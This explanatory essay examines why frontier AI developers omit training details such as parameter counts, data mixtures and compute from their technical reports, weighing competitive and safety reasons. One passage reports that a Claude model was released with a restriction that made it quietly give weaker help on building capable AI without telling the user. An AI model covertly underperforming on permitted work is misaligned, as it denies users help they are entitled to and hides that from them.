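# How frontier AI developers decide which training details to omit from technical reports

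## What a technical report can say about training

AI companies usually publish a document about a new model on the day they release it. A *technical report* looks like a scientific paper, with authors, tables and appendices, but it rarely goes through peer review. A *system card* covers what the model can do, what harm it might cause, how the company tested it and which safeguards it added. A *model card* is a shorter document of the same kind. The developer's own staff write all three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies with the most capable models (the "frontier" developers) now devote these documents mostly to test results. They used to explain how they made the model too, sometimes in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt a copy.

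*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card as a standard form that would let people compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. Its intended readers included engineers checking whether a model suits a task, programmers building a product on top of it, and other model developers, who could compare results and "make decisions about training their own system". The paper treated this help to other developers as a benefit, but companies that decline to publish training details now cite much the same thing as a reason to withhold them.

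System cards have since grown far beyond that form. Anthropic's routinely pass 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentator's review from September 2026. Very little of that concerns training. In the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, the contents list puts training data, crowd workers and the usage policy all on page 10. The "Model Data and Training" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. In the one sentence about data, OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The section doesn't give the model's size, the amount of data or the computing power, and is followed by long sections on safety testing. Practice varies between developers. In the comparison of cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Google's card for Gemini 3 has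 detailed sections on training data and architecture, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 has the most extensive safety evaluations.

### The terms

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each *token* that might come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

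*Parameters*, also called weights, are the adjustable values inside the model. Training changes them bit by bit to improve the model's predictions. The *parameter count* is the usual measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The *architecture* is how the parameters fit together. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide.

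The *data mixture* is the list of sources used in training, such as the open web, books and Wikipedia, with the share of each. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication.

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. After pretraining, it may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. In *post-training*, developers train it to answer. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some developers add a stage between the two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a "midtraining"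 stage on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text.

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a standard test of newspaper text, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, equivalent to a loss of about 3.02. The best earlier result under the same conditions was a perplexity of 35.8.

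Kaplan and colleagues trained many small and medium-sized models and found that loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow. With enough data, doubling the parameter count cuts the loss by about 5%. When they held the parameter count fixed and varied the model's depth and width over a wide range, the loss changed by only a few percent. An expert can therefore infer a good deal about a training run from a few totals, which is part of why developers hesitate to publish them.

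### Six times parameters times tokens

One rule of thumb connects size, data and compute:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the parameter count and D the number of training tokens.

The six is the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction would have been better, and it takes about twice as much work. At each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer below. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations. EleutherAI, a group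 that builds open models, writes the same sum as 2ND plus 4ND. The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward work is also approximate. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, it holds for most layers when the model processes data in large batches and rises towards three to one when the batches are small.

For GPT-3 the calculation is short:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

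*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations. That figure uses a parameter count of 174.6 billion, so an estimate based on the rounded count of 175 billion comes out slightly higher. The paper also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years of work for a machine doing a million billion operations every second.

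The rule omits the attention operation, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it typically took less than a tenth of the compute in the models they were considering. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers at the start, while DeepMind's later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. For a model as large as GPT-3, this difference changes the compute estimate by less than one percent.

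A more serious complication is that many recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters and each token passes through only a few of them. N then has to be the number of *active* parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, as described in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token, and Alibaba pretrained it on about 36 trillion tokens. The rule gives 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the figure for GPT-3, although the active part of the model is about a fiftieth of GPT-3's size. Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute by a factor of about nine.

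A developer who publishes any two of parameter count, token count and training compute has in effect published the third. Architecture details can also reveal the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues calculate it for a standard transformer as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. For GPT-3, that is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. A company that wants to keep its model's size private therefore also has to withhold either the number of layers or the width, and either the compute or the token count.

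### What OpenAI published about GPT-3

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which OpenAI published in May 2020, describes eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It gives each model's number of layers, width, number and size of attention heads, batch size and learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). All eight trained on 300 billion tokens. An appendix table lists the training compute for these models and several from other laboratories, and its caption explains the calculation.

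They also printed the data mixture:

| Share of training | Source | Tokens available | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| 22% | WebText2 | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| 8% | Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| 8% | Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| 3% | Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 consists of pages linked in posts on the forum Reddit that other users had voted up. OpenAI deliberately sampled the sources it thought better more often than their size warranted. As the last column shows, training went through Wikipedia more than three times and through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

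The appendices to "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describe how OpenAI trained GPT-3. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and ended with 570 gigabytes. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw web pages, used its scores to decide which pages to keep, and gave the exact rule, including its constant. They then removed near-duplicates, which shrank the data by another 10% on average. The appendices also give the settings of the training algorithm, including the 375 million tokens over which the learning rate warmed up. They disclose that a bug caused OpenAI's filter to miss some text that overlapped with its test questions, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated how much the remaining overlap affected the results.

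Another laboratory could have used the GPT-3 paper to plan its own version, but some details were missing. The paper names the type of chip, Nvidia's V100, and mentions a cluster provided by Microsoft, but doesn't give the number of chips or the length of the run. The larger gap is in the data. The paper lists each dataset's percentage of the training mixture, but it describes Books1 and Books2, which together made up 16%, only as "two internet-based books corpora". More details came out through a copyright suit. Hershberger (2025), in *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets*, reported that both datasets came from LibGen, an online library of pirated books. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had removed them from its systems in July 2022 and had later recovered copies for the plaintiffs.

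### Weights, methods and numbers

A developer decides separately whether to release a model's trained weights, its methods and its numbers, though people often call models "open" or "closed" as if openness were a single setting. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. The methods are the architecture, data filtering, training procedure and code. The numbers are the parameter count, token count, data mixture, compute and loss of a particular training run.

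OpenAI published most of the methods and numbers for GPT-3 but kept the weights private and sold access to the model over the internet. Meta, by contrast, has released the weights of successive generations of its Llama models. But Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?* that only the first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of each. Later reports gave broader descriptions or shares by category.

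Islam and Zaman checked 41 releases of models with downloadable weights against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. In 27 of them, the developers released little of the code or data behind the weights. These weights-only releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The other 14 came with substantial training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work, and averaged 16.1. Part of that gap comes from how the groups were defined, since available code and data also earned points. Of the 27 weights-only releases, 23 had documentation of the training data's size, but none had an adequate breakdown of its subject matter. Across all 41, only two met the strict criterion for training compute, though some developers who failed it had published chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail to count.

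A few developers still publish all their training details. The chipmaker AMD released the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and code for Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion parameters (2.8 billion active), alongside *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The *Olmo 3* report lists every source in its midtraining mixture, including a synthetic dataset that supplies 0.46% of the tokens. Neither model competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their developers lose less by publishing these details.

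The dispute over technical reports is about whether to publish training methods and numbers. OpenAI published pages of both for GPT-3, but less than three years later the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted nearly all such details. Whether to release a model's weights is a separate question, mostly about what strangers might do with a model they can copy and alter.

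## The GPT-4 report and the competitive reason

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released the same day, includes test results but omits most of what had made the GPT-3 paper useful to other laboratories. OpenAI wrote that, given "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", it would provide no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". The GPT-3 paper had covered every item on that list, at least in part. The phrase "or similar" extends the list to almost anything else a reader might ask about how OpenAI made the model.

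### What OpenAI did disclose

The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer that predicts the next token. OpenAI trained it on publicly available data, such as data from the internet, and on data licensed from other companies. The vast majority of the pretraining data dates from before the end of September 2021. After pretraining, OpenAI used *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains the model with scores based on people's judgements of its answers. The report names a few of the training datasets in notes on the model's test scores. OpenAI deliberately included data from the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two collections of mathematics problems, and accidentally included portions of a test called BIG-bench.

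The training method that the GPT-4 report describes most fully teaches the model when to refuse requests. OpenAI had GPT-4 grade the answers of the model in training against a human-written rubric, which sorted them into classes such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or disallowed content. The grade served as an extra reward, which the model earned by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A rival that copied this method would get a better-behaved chatbot but would be no closer to GPT-4's capabilities.

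OpenAI was also willing to show that it could predict the result of the training run. It trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute without looking at any partial results. The prediction closely matched the final loss on internal code that the model had not seen in training. OpenAI made similar forecasts for HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. These forecasts worked well for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did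 worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The chart of this result shows compute on its horizontal axis only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so a reader can see that the small models used a ten-thousandth of that total but cannot tell what the total was. The report gives the form of the equation but omits the fitted values of a, b and c.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and plain statements of the model's limitations together. That description is fair, but the survey is praising openness about how the model behaves, which harms a developer much less than openness about how to build one.

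### The promise to outside advisers

Right after the sentence on omissions, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of more transparency.

There is no public sign that OpenAI did this. It does not appear to have named any such adviser or published any advice, though it could have consulted people privately. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, but their job was to probe the model's behaviour. OpenAI also gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems, but that is different from telling them how it trained the models. In May 2024, fourteen months after the report, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored GPT-4 for its transparency index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the entry for GPT-4,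 gives no credit for the licence status of the training data, marks it "Not disclosed", and quotes only the 2023 report's sentence about public and licensed data. If outside advisers recommended more openness in the meantime, their advice had no effect on that item.

### Sutskever's explanations

The GPT-4 Technical Report lists competition and safety as reasons for omitting training details, without ranking them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked them in interviews published the day after the release.

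Sutskever told Kahn (2023), who covered the launch for Fortune, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly. Sutskever said safety would become a reason to limit information later, once models could easily do great harm. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, was a little more forthcoming about methods. He told Kahn that the company had spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pretraining, that some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users, and that GPT-4 had generated simulated conversations for its own training.

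Sutskever ranked the reasons in much the same way in an interview with The Verge, Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to produce, and that "many many companies" wanted to do the same. The safety side was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he said this would change as the models became more powerful. Asked why OpenAI had moved away from sharing its research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) was going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense.

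That last answer is about "open-sourcing" a model, which normally means releasing its weights. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights either. An argument against releasing a very powerful model doesn't explain why a company should stop publishing details such as the number of layers. Sutskever's stated reason for withholding those details was competition.

Vincent also asked whether OpenAI had withheld details of its training data because it feared copyright claims. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

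Sutskever made the same distinction six weeks later in a talk at Stanford (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He granted that open models prevent power from concentrating in the hands of those who build them, but argued that it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models of the future. He said the models of the time were not that capable, while acknowledging that OpenAI was already closed. This suggests that competition was the main reason for withholding details in 2023, and that the safety reason was mostly about future models.

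### How a published detail helps a rival

The most basic thing a competitor can learn from a report is that an approach works. A laboratory has more ideas than it can test at full scale, and knowing what succeeded elsewhere helps it choose among them. Even the GPT-4 report revealed that loss curves stayed predictable up to the scale of GPT-4, the leading model at the time. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, showed that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. It did not explain the training method, and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

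A description of the method saves a rival from repeating failed experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a section on what did not work. DeepSeek tried training a second model to score each step of the reasoning, and it tried searching through branching partial answers, as game-playing programs do, but it gave up on both. Another laboratory might still make either idea work, but after reading the report it would probably try them last. The GPT-3 paper similarly saved its readers work by printing the exact rule for choosing web pages.

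A model's parameter count can also expose a company's costs. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, since it needs only the forward pass. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^17 operations to produce a million tokens. A chip that manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would take 500 seconds, and if it rents for $2 an hour, the arithmetic costs about 28 cents. The true cost of generating text is often several times higher, because chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Still, a rival or a large customer who knew the parameter count could compare such an estimate with the price. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but outsiders who don't know the model's size can only guess how much of that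 is profit.

In March 2025 DeepSeek published the cost of running its models for one day and the revenue they could theoretically have earned. Renting the chips cost $87,072, and revenue would have been $562,027 if every token had sold at the full price of R1, a profit of 545% on cost. DeepSeek noted that its real revenue was much lower because it offered discounts and gave some services away. Even so, competitors could now see how far DeepSeek might cut its prices.

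### Which details are worth most

Reinforcement learning methods are probably the most valuable withheld details to a rival today. Outsiders can't infer them from the finished model, and failed experiments are expensive. A rival can also apply a good method to a pretrained model it already has or has downloaded, without first paying for a larger pretraining run.

To find a good data mixture, developers train many small models on different proportions and hope that the results carry over to a large one. A published table lets competitors skip much of that work, though the proportions transfer imperfectly between laboratories. GPT-3's 60% share for filtered Common Crawl depended on how well OpenAI had filtered it, and a laboratory with a worse filter might have done better with a smaller share.

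If a developer discloses its training compute, rivals learn how big a budget was enough to reach a given result. That helps them plan and persuade investors, but they still have to buy or rent the chips. Outsiders can also estimate compute from a developer's data centres and the length of its training runs.

Parameter count is probably the least competitively sensitive of these details. It would have ranked higher in March 2023, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how large a model had to be to reach GPT-4's level. Since then, several developers have released strong models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and experts can use published loss curves to work out a sensible size for a given amount of compute. Parameter count is now sensitive mainly because of its link to costs and margins, for which the number of active parameters matters more than the total.

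This order doesn't fit Sutskever's answer to The Verge, in which he treated data and parameter count as equally valuable technology. The behaviour of more open developers is also weak evidence against it. They often describe their reinforcement learning in detail and say little about their data, which could mean that data is the more valuable secret, but could also reflect a legal risk that data carries and a training algorithm doesn't.

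### Amodei on efficiency gains

The clearest public account of what these secrets are worth is *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It describes "compute multipliers", improvements that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, such as changes to the architecture or better ways of running a model on its chips. Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2 times, sometimes finds one of about 2 times, and very occasionally finds one of about 10 times.

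Efficiency gains multiply if they are independent. Three small gains of 1.2× and a medium one of 2× combine to about 3.5×, so a training run that would have cost $100 million costs about $29 million. Amodei argues that companies usually spend the savings on a stronger model because a more capable system is worth so much.

The essay also contains a guess that such improvements add up to about a factor of four per year across the field. At that rate, a secret that gives a twofold improvement equals six months of everyone else's progress, and one that gives a 1.2-fold improvement equals about seven weeks. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that spies were probably after them. A secret that short would easily fit in a technical report, and its value explains why companies worry about disclosing methods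 that look minor.

Anthropic even limited what its own product would tell people about training AI. It released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that made the model give weaker help with building highly capable AI, including designing pretraining pipelines and systems for spreading training over many machines, without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic has since modified this restriction. Slowing down others' AI development can serve safety as well as market position, so it's unclear which motive was stronger.

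### Developers that publish their recipes

If published details help rivals so much, publishing them should hurt DeepSeek and its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI competitively. Both release the weights of their main models and technical reports that give the parameter count, the number of training tokens and much of the method. DeepSeek even published the chip-hours for its V3 model.

Rivals did use what DeepSeek published. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (July 2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and an architecture that closely follows DeepSeek-V3, whose report had come out only about seven months earlier. Moonshot kept the layer width and DeepSeek's method of compressing the attention step's memory, but raised the number of expert blocks per layer from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. A direct competitor thus started from DeepSeek's finished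 design and used its own experiments to improve it, as the competitive reason predicts.

But Moonshot also contributed to the research it drew on. It trained K2 with a modified version of Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that the researcher Keller Jordan had published with collaborators in late 2024. Moonshot had earlier reported that Muon needed only about half the compute of the standard method in its tests, and it published the changes that made Muon work for large models. Developers who publish their methods can build on each other's improvements, but a company that keeps its methods secret can read the same papers and do the same. Publishing therefore has to bring the publisher some other benefit.

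One benefit for DeepSeek is recruitment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead, that the company loses little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. DeepSeek's research was also funded by High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, so it has depended less than OpenAI or Anthropic on selling access at a high margin. Moonshot had been losing attention to DeepSeek, and its open release of K2 brought outside programmers back. K2's licence requires very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. Both companies' detailed reports also made their claims about cheap training easier for foreign customers to believe.

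These are mostly benefits for a challenger. A company with a less famous product and fewer chips gains a lot from attention and loses little when a competitor copies a design. The leader already has the attention, and publishing would help its competitors catch up. The competitive reason is therefore compatible with the examples of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which show that its force depends on a company's position and how it makes money. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this point in July 2024, when he defended the open release of Llama partly by arguing that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business.

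### Do the secrets spread anyway?

A stronger reply to the competitive reason is that rivals find withheld methods themselves, and the best-documented case is o1. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 without disclosing the method. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot published *Kimi k1.5* within days. Both companies had found that fairly simple reinforcement learning, which rewards the model mainly for correct final answers, was enough to produce long and useful reasoning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

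Researchers also take what they know to new companies. Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on scaling laws, all co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Some facts also leak. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters.

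So secrecy seems to protect a method for months, not years, but that can still be useful because the market moves quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks later. A method that stays secret for four months can give its owner an advantage through one or two releases, which is probably worth more to the company than the goodwill from publishing. The o1 case also somewhat understates the value of secrecy, because the announcement told everyone which approach to try.

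Independent discovery weakens the case for keeping old details secret. If a method's competitive value fades within a year, a company that withheld details only for competitive reasons could publish a full account of each model once it had been replaced. Old figures would still reveal something about a developer's habits, such as how fast it scales up, but much less than current ones. Stanford's entry for GPT-4 shows that OpenAI still had not published such an account in 2024, when several rivals had models of similar ability.

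### How the omission spread

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, said in March 2023 that OpenAI had every right as a business to keep its details private but was setting a "bad precedent", as Vincent reported. Other companies quickly followed that precedent.

Google had published the number of parameters (540 billion), training tokens (780 billion) and chips (6,144) for PaLM, its leading language model of 2022, along with a table showing each data source's share. The *PaLM 2 Technical Report* of May 2023, two months after GPT-4's, states that Google was withholding further details of the model's size and architecture. It does disclose that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. Within a week, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6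 trillion tokens. Google's first Gemini report, in December 2023, gives parameter counts only for the two smallest versions, which run on phones (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later put an embargo on some of its research papers.

Anthropic never made a practice of fully disclosing how it trained its commercial models, though its early research papers gave the sizes of their models, up to 52 billion parameters. Its Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and data Anthropic generated itself. The card names the cloud providers and programming frameworks but omits the models' size, the number of training tokens and the amount of compute used.

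Meta is a more complicated case. Since it released Llama's weights, anyone could count the parameters, and it kept publishing token counts and chip-hours too. Its account of the data became vaguer, as Islam and Zaman noted:

| Model | Date | Training tokens | What Meta published about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Up to 1.4 trillion | Seven sources with the share of each, led by Common Crawl at 67% |
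| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 2 trillion | A new mix of public sources, excluding Meta's own products |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | About 15 trillion | Four categories: general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, other languages 8% |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 22 or 40 trillion, depending on the model | Public and licensed data plus material from Meta's products, with no shares |

Competition can't be the whole explanation here, because Meta was giving away a finished model that rivals could study. In July 2023, days before Meta released Llama 2, authors sued the company over the use of their books. The original Llama report had named a collection of books as one of its training sources.

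### The newest documents

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, contains even less about data than its recent predecessors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, still named three broad kinds of source, which the Astra card does not. In the Astra card, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to changes in the composition of the pretraining data but does not describe them. OpenAI does publish the figures customers need to use the model. Its reference page for programmers, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists how much text the model can take in at once (1,050,000 tokens), how much it can produce (128,000) and its knowledge cutoff (April 30, 2026).

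A form required by the European Union gives a hint about the size of the training data. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticked the highest box for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and the highest boxes for images, audio and video. The text box has no upper limit, and its lower limit is less than Meta had used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier. Without a parameter count, readers can't use this figure to estimate compute. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has one entry for data and training and about a dozen for assessing potentially dangerous capabilities.

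The wording of Claude's cards has hardly changed since 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes a "proprietary mix", now of public internet data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions deduplication, names Anthropic's web crawler and gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff. The training section gives no parameter count, token count or compute. The card for the 5.2 models followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote one sentence about that card's training summary, finding no meaningful differences from earlier versions.

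Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro discloses somewhat more about architecture. It identifies the model as a mixture-of-experts transformer trained on Google's own TPU chips, and it lists the kinds of data used, including data from users of Google's products. It omits the number of experts, the total and active parameter counts, and the training compute.

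## The safety reason and the charge that it hides a commercial one

OpenAI also gave "safety implications" as a reason for disclosing so little about how it made GPT-4, though Sutskever told Kahn that competition mattered more. Researchers had worked out the safety reason in some detail before any leading developer used it to leave a parameter count out of a report. It contains two arguments that people often treat as one. The misuse argument is that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments might use published training methods. The acceleration argument is that ordinary rival companies, which mean no harm, would use them to build stronger AI sooner.

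### The Charter and GPT-2

In April 2018, when OpenAI still published most of its research, it issued a statement of principles called the Charter. OpenAI wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The passage doesn't mention commercial reasons for publishing less.

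OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. It quoted the Charter and said it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It released a small version but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It did publish the full model's parameter count (1.5 billion) and described the data as 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

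The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled this much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI then looked for evidence, and released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during the nine-month release. Four outside institutions studied the model, some under a legal agreement that OpenAI later published as a template. OpenAI also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals, who are harder to observe.

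Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of GPT-2, partly to show that this could be done. A student in Munich planned to do the same but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" would no longer work for GPT-2, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. Other groups had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI finished the staged release anyway so that later developers would have a complete example to study.

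When OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights for safety reasons, it still considered the model's size safe to publish. It shared the model with outsiders in the meantime and released the weights once the danger looked small. With GPT-4, OpenAI did not publish the model's size, and it neither shared the other training details with outsiders nor released them later. GPT-4 was far more capable, which could justify more caution, but the added danger came mainly from what people could do with the model, and OpenAI was selling access to it.

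### The misuse argument

Applied to training details, the argument runs as follows:

1. A published detail tells some people how to build a dangerous model, and they could not have worked it out or found it elsewhere.
2. Those people have the chips, data and staff to use it.
3. Some of them would do serious harm with the result.
4. The detail helps attackers more than it helps the people defending against them.
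5. So publishing it increases harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the most careful treatment in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They point out that AI researchers who favoured openness had borrowed their arguments from computer security. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, the maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Misuse of AI is often harder to defend against, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice, which can't be patched. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in "a significant fraction of cases". They deliberately excluded the other benefits of publication, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

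The same paper explains why the argument is weaker for a training recipe than for a finished model. Publication most helps people with enough skill to apply a piece of knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Weights help people who can't afford to train a model, code helps people with modest skills, and scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had almost reached it themselves. A technical report without code or weights therefore helps well-funded companies and governments most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A fraudster or a terrorist cell could not use GPT-4's layer count, and would do better to download a model that is already trained.

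This cost barrier falls over time. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years and $1.6 million in three. But by then people could probably download a similarly capable model for free, so the recipe would still add little to what they could do. The misuse argument is strongest for a method that cheaply adds a dangerous skill to a model people can already download.

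Training methods are therefore the most plausible thing to withhold for safety reasons. For example, a new reinforcement learning technique for teaching a model to plan laboratory work could help a group that had a few hundred chips and could not pretrain a large model itself.

Disclosing the data mixture carries little safety risk. Learning that 60% of the data came from the web, for example, doesn't help anyone cause harm. An exception would be a list of dangerous papers that the developer had filtered out. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an "attention hazard" because the information is already public, but pointing to it saves an adversary the search. A developer can leave out such a list and still publish the share of data from each source. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI disclosed that it had removed some sexual text from the pretraining data and that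 it had found this text with automated classifiers and a word list.

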